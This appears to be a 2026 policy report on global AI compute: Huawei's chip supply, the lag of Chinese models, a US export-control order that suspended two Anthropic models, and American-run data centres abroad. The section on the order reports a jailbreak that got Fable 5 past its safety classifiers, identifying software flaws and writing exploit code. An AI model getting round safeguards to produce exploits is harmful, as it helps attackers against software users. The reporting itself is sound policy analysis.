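Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would still be only 11% of Nvidia's. In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies, but the first Ascend chip to use this technique isn't due until 2030.

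Software is another obstacle, especially for training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, but only for inference. That order is half of Huawei's expected 950DT output for 2026.

A Huawei-led team says it used 1,000 Ascend chips to *post-train*, or further train, an already trained DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If Meituan is right, Chinese chips can already support large training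 runs, though most developers still seem to prefer Nvidia's.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. The estimate excludes one zone because it had too few cooling towers for AI servers. Coloured ghosting around the fans in some images suggested that the fans were turning and the buildings were in use.

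An estimate based on Huawei's sales over time puts the site's stock at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity in early November 2026, and the share fell to between 5% and 6% as Colossus 2 grew during the month.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's power at 170 MW, which works out to about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with almost 1,200 at Colossus 2. China's plentiful electricity can compensate for inefficient chips only if Huawei makes enough of them. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, a tenth of what Colossus 2 already has.

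Horinger is still big enough for large-scale training. In theory, its chips could do more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a four-month run, over 30 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Huawei's weaker software would reduce that, but probably not below the threshold.

### Three months behind

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but at parity with China in AI models.

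Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares it with public closed models on an index that combines many tests. The first closed model to match Kimi's score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 64 days earlier. The lag grows every day until a better open model appears, and by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, although Amazon is one of the five hyperscalers.

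Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open models take about 4.4 months to match closed ones on the length of task they can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. All these comparisons use public models, and American developers may have had stronger private ones.

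A lag of even six months is surprisingly short if national compute determines capability. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and IFP puts growth in the training compute of leading models at about fivefold a year. If Chinese developers trained with a seventh of the compute and everything else were equal, the lag would be:

5^years = 7, so years ≈ 1.2

That is more than 14 months. Several things could explain the difference.

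A single four-month training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 24,000 H100s, little more than 1% of what China had at the end of 2025. The chip shortage probably limits experiments and the number of customers developers can serve more than it limits individual training runs. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, although lower prices also contribute to this gap.

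Chinese developers may also use compute more efficiently. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, attributes Kimi K3's strength to Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and network design. In Moonshot's own experiments, one change to how layers of the network share information achieved the same performance with 20% less training compute. Offsetting a sevenfold disadvantage would take about nine independent improvements of that size. American developers can also copy any that Moonshot publishes.

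If Moonshot trained its models on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips, their quality is weak evidence of what China could do with Huawei's chips alone. The remote-access rule of November 2026 will provide a better test of that.

Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called *distillation*. This could explain the lag of a few months in the data, since followers need the leader's model first. Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation contributes, because none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with full details of its training data.

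Benchmarks may also overstate Chinese models' abilities, because developers can tune a model for well-known tests. But an independent index ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, although the model beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). The longer lag in cybersecurity suggests that overall scores miss some weaknesses, but that lag is still well under 14 months.

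The best-supported explanation for how China trains strong models with a low share of compute seems to be that a single run uses a small number of chips, though access to foreign chips probably matters too. A low national share therefore doesn't prevent a country from training strong models, as long as one developer can get enough chips together.

### What a smaller jurisdiction could copy

A smaller country could copy some of China's work on models. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights and adapt them with far less compute than Moonshot needed to train the model. A country with one large computing site and a capable developer could also train its own model, and its companies could rent chips abroad more easily than Chinese companies can.

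Copying the chip industry would be much harder. China has its own foundry, memory makers and packaging companies, and a domestic market large enough to absorb inferior chips, but its leading designer, Huawei, still produces only a few percent as much compute as Nvidia. A country that lost access to Nvidia's chips couldn't count on getting Huawei's instead. Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeds supply, according to Shilov (2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

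For a country that can still buy foreign chips, doing so is far cheaper than replacing them. About 350,000 of Nvidia's B300s would match Huawei's output for 2026 and cost $14 billion at Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 each, excluding the data centres to house them.

Stockpiling is easier to copy. The memory that Chinese companies bought before the controls took effect has helped sustain Huawei's production for almost two years. A smaller country could buy spare accelerators and parts while it has access to them, but their value would fade quickly. If world capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a reserve equal to 1% of the world's compute would fall to about 0.4% after one year.

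## The June 2026 US order on two Anthropic models

A country that buys foreign chips can keep using them after the supply stops, but if it relies on models run by a foreign company, it loses them when the company cuts off access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, and the company switched them off for every customer worldwide. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular advanced AI model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

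### From release to restored access

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the version for the general public, came with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead.

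At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered even its own foreign employees. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

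On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
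|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Selected organisations |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | General public | Selected organisations |

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company, privately and with immediate effect. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Lutnick's letter cited the department's powers to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

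The letter covered foreigners in the United States through a rule on *deemed exports*. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an Indian engineer on a work visa opens a controlled file at their employer's office in San Francisco, the employer has exported the file to India under the rule. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

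The rule fits a model's weights fairly well, because anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. But customers never receive the weights; they send a prompt to a server and get an answer back. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that a control on the weights alone would therefore not have affected ordinary users, but would have locked out some of Anthropic's own researchers, including people who might have fixed the problem.

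To apply the order to customers, the government had to treat access to a running model as a release of technology. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, finds this a considerable stretch. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS's older opinions that remote computing is not an export also count against the order. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

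The government had two possible replies. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer might be technology if it contained, for example, working code for a cyberattack. That would justify controlling some answers, but it could justify banning all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous ones. The government could also point to distillation, which lets foreign developers extract part of what the weights contain. The Harvard essay compares this with *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed export rule doesn't cover object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work.

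The order also required a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or use, though its stated reason was the risk of diversion to Chinese or Russian military intelligence. That risk doesn't obviously justify such a broad requirement, and Mayer Brown could find no precedent for using those grounds this way.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. When BIS restricted rented computing in November, it chose the safer course of regulating how operators use their chips.

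### Why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have been quick, but it would have missed every foreigner in the United States. One business account may serve thousands of employees of many nationalities. Greenberg Traurig adds that many requests involve no logged-in user, because companies build models into their own software, which sends prompts automatically. Anthropic could perhaps have collected passports and rewritten contracts over several months, but the order applied at once, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

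So Americans lost both models too, although the order didn't forbid them to use either. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, thinks it plausible that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls to do it. This fits an administration official's account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration first asked Anthropic to pause the release, and sent the letter after that failed. Export law gives the Commerce Department no direct way to stop Americans from using an American product at home, but the order had that effect because Anthropic couldn't apply it selectively.

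### The dispute over the jailbreak

In the letter, Lutnick said he was acting because of the risk that the models would be diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that he gave no details. The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing. They had found a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

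The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, which might take a few weeks.

Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other models could find them without a jailbreak. It published its test results at the end of the month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit. The company also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the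 government's standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

If those tests are right, the case for the order is much weaker, because Chinese military intelligence would hardly need to get round Anthropic's safeguards for help that a Chinese model could already give. The tests are Anthropic's own, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position. Anthropic also reports that government researchers who tested its safeguards before and after its June changes agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

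The government still had reason to worry about what the jailbreak might lead to. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind a set of filters, so a more general bypass would have given the public the abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release widely. Nobody had found one, but officials who had just learned of a narrow bypass couldn't be sure how long that would last. A short pause to investigate would have been easier to defend than an indefinite ban with no published reasons.

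Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The dispute was also political. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

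### What Anthropic agreed to

The partial clearance of 26 June followed talks between Lutnick and senior Anthropic executives. Lutnick's letter, quoted in Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted the listed organisations "and their foreign national employees" as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. A French engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5, but the French government's cybersecurity experts could not. He kept the right to change the list "at any time".

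His letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic, which Sobhan (2026) summarises in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The letter ends with a warning that the department may restore the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

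Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. For future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised the US government access before a broad release, staff to help with testing and a significant amount of compute.

Spencer Fane points out that the letter has no defined criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. This is in tension with an executive order of 2 June, in which President Trump set up voluntary testing of advanced models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. A developer that declines a voluntary request now knows it may face similar controls. OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners after the administration asked it to, as Wingrove and Metz (2026)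 report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

### Reactions in Brussels, Paris and Evian

The European Commission responded within two days. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier agreed that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission also saw a further argument for European technological independence, which the Cloud and AI Development Act and other laws it had proposed earlier in the month were meant to support. The discrimination had little practical effect until 26 June, because Americans had also lost access to the models. On that date, only American organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

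In France, the order prompted a debate about sovereignty. Paul Midy, a deputy in the Assemblée nationale, asked what the French would say if their nuclear deterrent or their fighter jets' ability to take off depended on a decision by Trump. Another speaker asked the economy minister what sovereign alternatives France could count on the next time a foreign power cut off access to AI. According to Newsday (2026), President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials took the dangers of advanced models seriously, but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist". He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

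Macron also hosted the G7 summit in Evian from 15 to 17 June, where the order overshadowed the discussions on AI. A researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". Reuters reported in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) that delegates raised the idea, mainly with Lutnick at the opening dinner, of exempting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Europeans had a practical reason to want such an exemption, because no European bank had access to Mythos and banks are likely targets of attacks that use such models.

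European leaders mostly appealed to American self-interest. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the summit that American and European financial systems are interconnected, so both sides gain if Europeans can use the best models safely (The National, 2026). Macron said nobody would buy American AI if they feared that it could disappear at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

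In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how advanced AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, but they announced no scheme for access. Nine days later, Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" to mean American organisations. Macron's warning may have had some influence, because Rozenshtein thought the government wanted to end the dispute quickly for fear of damaging confidence in American AI. But the known terms of the settlement concern Anthropic's safeguards and its cooperation with Washington, and they give foreign governments nothing.

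### The order worked through the developer

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says it had offered Fable 5 from Stockholm and northern Virginia since the model's release. On the night of the US government's order, it revoked access to both restricted models "for all users in all regions". According to a copy of its notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), it did so at Anthropic's request. The Stockholm servers could still run other models, including Opus 4.8.

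The United States used the developer's nationality, one of the four points where a government can exert control over AI. It didn't need to stop any chips, and there is no sign that it had to order Amazon separately. The Swedish government could have cut off the site's electricity, but it had no practical way to make two American companies keep serving a model there.

A Swedish operator might have made the order harder to enforce. If Anthropic had given such a company the weights, the company could physically have kept the model running after the letter arrived. But Lutnick's letter also covered transfers of the models between and within foreign countries (Cyber Security News, 2026). BIS might have had to send the Swedish company its own letter, since an "is informed" letter binds the company that receives it. The operator would then have had to weigh keeping one model against its future supply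 of Nvidia chips, which depends on the same agency. Anthropic could also have ended the contract. European ownership of the servers would probably have provided some time and a legal argument.

### Would more European compute have helped?

More compute in Europe wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running in June. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI compute, and its own citizens lost access to the model too. A larger European share could matter in other ways, but European experts disagree about how much.

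Shamir, an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, sees compute as bargaining power. Leading developers are so short of it that by May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to pay xAI, a direct competitor, $1.25 billion a month to rent chips at Colossus. Shamir argues that if developers like Anthropic depended on European data centres and customers, an American restriction would hurt American companies more and become less likely. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute similarly wants Europe to secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* includes his proposal among several.

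A reader replying to Shamir's article objected that the order also applied to foreigners inside American laboratories, so the company's obedience to its own government mattered, not the location of its servers. The reader wrote that Europe could host all of Colossus and "still find the switch wired to legal jurisdiction".

The reply is right about what happens once an order exists. Bargaining power, if it works at all, works before then, and in this case it had another weakness. Anthropic already opposed the order and wanted its foreign customers back, so a European threat against its data centres would have punished a company that agreed with Europe. The threat would have had to worry the US government. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, doubts that any other country is close enough to the US in data centres or chip production to do that, according to Axios' *The hidden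 risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Europe, with 3% to 5% of the world's compute, is not. A contract with a developer has the same problem, because Anthropic can't promise to ignore a licence requirement. Only a commitment from the US government would protect European customers, and Lutnick reserved the right to change his mind even about American ones.

The other use for European compute is to train and run alternatives. The order wouldn't have affected a model that a European company trained and ran itself. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and operate its own capable models, and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment" of joint investment. Röttger thinks Europe can't compete with models like Fable 5 however much it spends. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says the French developer Mistral has "fallen far behind" and that Europe lacks both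 large data centres and the electricity for them. More compute would remove one of these obstacles but wouldn't by itself produce a developer able to match Anthropic, and any new European model would arrive years after the decision to build it.

Open-weight models are a faster fallback, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a user has already downloaded. Leicht expects Chinese models to be an attractive backup for some purposes. European companies hardly needed a backup in June, because the order left GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models available. Shamir judged the economic damage modest.

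If the United States restricted all its leading models at once, European compute would matter a great deal. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 10 to 12 GW between them by the end of 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that half of this serves users and that a fifth of those users are European:

11 GW × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1 GW

Replacing that service with open-weight models of similar efficiency would take more than half of the roughly 2 GW that Europe is due to have by then. Much of that capacity will already be in use, and some of it, such as the site at Sines, serves American companies.

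## Data centres outside the United States run by American companies

Many countries depend on foreign data-centre operators. Sweden, for example, depended on Amazon, which withdrew Fable 5 from its Stockholm servers in June 2026. American companies run almost half of the data-centre projects outside the United States, measured by investment, which may give the US government some control over computing power that is already abroad. The European Union has proposed a law to reduce its dependence, but it mainly covers purchases by public bodies and would not apply to private AI training.

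### How researchers found 775 projects

Richardson and colleagues made the most detailed count of who runs data centres abroad. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies to build them. If the tool found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They took no information directly from AI-written summaries, and a person reviewed every entry. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total.

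For each project the researchers recorded 26 variables, including its value, the year it was announced, any reported use for AI and the nationality of the companies involved. A company counted as the operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. The team started with a list of well-known operators, such as Amazon's AWS, Huawei and the French company OVH, then checked what each one did in each project.

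This definition covers companies with very different amounts of control. The list includes Equinix, which mostly rents out space, power and cooling for other companies' servers. Equinix could cut the electricity to a training run, but it would usually know much less than AWS about what a customer's chips were doing. It can also be unclear which company operates a site. For example, a researcher could classify the Portuguese site at Sines as British because of Nscale or American because of Microsoft.

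### Who runs them

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese (including in China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few projects, but on these figures theirs are worth about four times as much on average as the others. The value of many projects is unknown, however. Measured by value, 26 countries have identified American operators but no identified Chinese ones, eight have the reverse, and only five, including Norway and Saudi Arabia, have both.

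Richardson and colleagues estimate that foreign companies operate about 53% of the total value. That seems slightly too high, because it adds the whole Chinese share to the American one. Most of the Chinese share is in China, where those companies aren't foreign. Chinese companies operate only 1% of the value outside China, so the foreign total should be about 49%.

The biggest gap in the data is the 36% of value with no known operator. American companies' share would be 48% if they ran none of it and 84% if they ran all of it. Among projects with a known operator, they account for about 75% of the value. Their true share is probably lower, because reporters are more likely to name Amazon or Microsoft than a small local company.

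Investment is also an imperfect measure of computing power. A billion dollars buys far fewer AI chips if most of it goes on land, construction and ordinary servers. Some planned projects will never open. About 12% of all projects had reported setbacks such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers, compared with 25% in France and the Netherlands and 27% in Ireland. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the announcement of the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi.

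The wording of the search may also have skewed the sample. A search for sovereign projects and partnerships with large companies is likely to find deals with American cloud companies, but it could miss ordinary data centres that nobody calls sovereign. The study is good evidence that American companies are by far the largest foreign operators, though it can't show whether they run half or three quarters of the AI compute outside the United States.

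### How far American jurisdiction could extend

To estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim jurisdiction over, Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States:

54% + (46% × 48%) ≈ 76%

Using the American share of AI projects instead gives 80%. But the 54% comes from a count of large cloud data centres of all kinds, and AI chips are more concentrated. The customs-based estimate from October 2026 puts 72% of AI compute in the United States and about 10% in China. Since the study found almost no AI investment with Chinese operators, its 56% is best applied to the remaining 18% of the world's compute:

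72% + (18% × 56%) ≈ 82%

Data centres that American companies run abroad add about ten percentage points to the share of the world's AI compute that the US government can reach on its own territory. They hold more than half of the AI compute outside the United States and China.

Richardson and colleagues expect that, even when a data centre's operator is American, the US government would have to negotiate many of its claims with the country where the data centre is. It would also need a law that allowed it to demand something specific from the operator.

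### Getting data and stopping a training run

The CLOUD Act is the best-known law giving American investigators access to data stored abroad. Congress passed it in 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to give American investigators emails stored in Ireland. With a warrant from an American judge, prosecutors can require a provider to hand over customer data under its control, even if the data is in another country.

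Propp (2026) explains in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* why this still troubles European governments. The EU and the United States began negotiating a joint procedure for such requests in 2019, but the talks have stalled under the second Trump administration. In 2026 the Dutch government cited the Act when it blocked an American company from buying the Dutch firm that operates the national ID system.

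The CLOUD Act governs access to evidence. If a developer trained a model on AWS servers in Frankfurt, American investigators might be able to get the developer's stored data, activity logs or even a copy of the weights. They would need a criminal case, and encryption might prevent AWS from reading the files. The training run would continue, because a warrant for data doesn't require the operator to stop serving the customer.

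US sanctions can cut a customer off from American-run data centres outside the United States. In February 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on senior officials of the International Criminal Court, who then lost access to Visa, Mastercard, Amazon and other services. If it imposed similar sanctions on an AI developer, American cloud companies would have to stop serving that developer from their data centres in Frankfurt as well as those in Virginia.

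| American law | What it demands of an operator abroad | Effect on a training run |
|---|---|---|
| CLOUD Act | Hand over data for a criminal case | The run continues |
| Sanctions | Stop serving a named person or company | The run ends |
| Remote-access rule of November 2026 | Get a licence to serve a large Chinese customer | The run needs US approval |

None of these laws gives the US government a direct way to make a foreign developer test a model or change its safeguards. The government could only threaten a cut-off to get the developer to agree.

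American law can also reach European companies. OVH has acknowledged that it complies with the CLOUD Act, and Canadian prosecutors have ordered it to supply data for a criminal case. Several EU countries, including France, Ireland and Spain, can also demand evidence stored abroad. The EU has laws meant to counteract foreign sanctions and data requests, but Propp judges that they haven't been notably effective. A company with important business in the United States may decide that breaking European law is cheaper than breaking American law.

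### Operators as record-keepers

Governments could also have operators regularly help supervise AI, as Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). Operators would verify their customers' identities, much as banks do, and keep records of the large ones. They would also help check what developers say about their training runs and cut off customers that break the rules, and they could report any training run above a set size.

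An operator can estimate the size of a run without looking at the customer's data, because it already knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes:

10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 7 million chip-hours

If the developer reached 60% of the peak, it would need only 4.6 million H100-hours. A government that wanted to catch nearly every such run could therefore ask about any customer that used more than about that amount on one cluster. Some of those customers would be running finished models, but Heim and colleagues argue that operators can often tell training from inference using technical information they already have.

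The proposal works best when the developer and the operator are different companies. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips, so another company could confirm their figures. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so they would be reporting on themselves.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement came from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, when the rule was still a proposal.

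The remote-access rule of November 2026 brings back part of the identity check by requiring operators to find out whether a large customer has a Chinese parent company. But it doesn't create a general register of training runs. If a French or Indian developer rents 20,000 chips in Spain from an American company, the rule doesn't require the company to tell any government about it.

### Could Europe demand the same records?

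European governments could probably impose such duties on American operators in Europe, since a state can regulate business on its own territory. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, for example, already requires cloud companies that are critical to the financial sector to manage risks and test their response to incidents, wherever their headquarters are. A similar law could require every large data centre in the EU to identify its customers and report training runs above 10^25 FLOP.

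The EU would have good ways to enforce its rules on American-run data centres in its territory. Regulators could fine the local subsidiary, inspect the site or, in an extreme case, have its electricity cut off. The operator couldn't easily move the building or its grid connection elsewhere.

However, a customer that disliked the reporting rule could choose a site outside the EU for its next training run. Even if nobody left, European regulators would learn only about training in Europe, which is a small part of the world total. The US government could get reports from American operators at home and abroad, which would cover most of the rest. Europeans would therefore learn much more from an agreement to share American records than from a law of their own, but the US government would first have to collect those records.

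### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU's main proposal on cloud computing is the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, published on 3 June 2026. It is meant to increase the number of data centres in the EU and make public services less dependent on foreign providers.

The Commission reports that EU companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and hasn't recovered. Microsoft, Amazon and Google together have more than 70% of the market. These figures cover all kinds of cloud services, so they don't show who runs the AI chips in Europe.

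The Act would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services. The table combines descriptions by Propp and Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. The last column gives the Commission's estimates of how many public contracts would need each level.

| Level | Main requirements | Who checks | Share of contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data and infrastructure in the EU; no duty to tell foreign governments about unexploited software flaws | The provider itself | About 70% |
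| 2 | Operating staff in the EU; protection against foreign access to data and foreign orders to stop the service | Independent auditor | About 20% |
| 3 | Ownership and control in the EU or an approved country | Independent auditor | Under 10% |
| 4 | No foreign control, even from an approved country; effective control over all software components | Independent auditor | About 1% |

A service must also meet all the requirements of the lower levels. A country can be approved for level 3 only if it has no measures, including sanctions, that could force a provider to disrupt its service. The United States would have great difficulty meeting that condition.

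When buying services, all public bodies would have to choose ones at level 1 or above. National governments and EU institutions would then assess which activities matter for public order, in areas such as defence, policing, energy and health, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. The Commission could overrule a national government that chose the wrong level. A public body could buy an unapproved service in exceptional cases, for instance if no adequate alternative existed or the approved ones were disproportionately expensive.

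Cloud companies need to meet a level only if they want to sell to these public bodies. Private companies in critical sectors, such as energy and transport, could carry out similar assessments voluntarily. The Commission could later make the assessments compulsory for some of these companies.

The other half of the Commission's proposal is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity. Its document gives the deadline as 2030 in one place and "the next five-to-seven years" in another. Capacity would have to grow by about 32% a year to triple by 2030, or by 17% a year to triple by 2033. Each member state where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone", where developers would get a permit decision within 12 months.

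Meeting the target of tripling data centre capacity wouldn't guarantee that Europe kept its present share of AI compute, because AI computing is growing faster than that elsewhere. If Europe's AI capacity tripled from 2 GW at the end of 2026 to 6 GW in 2031, it would have less than 2% of the 370 GW that Europe 2031 forecasts for the world. The target covers data centres of all kinds, however, so AI capacity could grow faster than the total.

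The two halves of the Act may also conflict. The plan for acceleration zones does not reserve them for European companies, and Inside Global Tech expects that the zones could save hyperscalers time and money. If Amazon and Microsoft build most of the new sites, Europe will have more computing power, but American companies will operate more of it.

### Where the Act stands

The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both approve the Act. They decide on an equal footing, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The Council had already asked for common criteria for sovereign cloud services in December 2025. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of the Parliament presented a report on the proposal on 11 November 2026. They argued that the Act should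 give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry grow.

The two institutions still have to agree on a text. The assurance levels are likely to be one of the main points of dispute, according to Inside Global Tech. Most of the Act would apply a year after it entered into force, and a public body that had to change provider could take up to another 12 months. If the Act entered into force at the end of 2027, for example, some public bodies could still be moving their data at the end of 2029.

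### Too strict or too weak?

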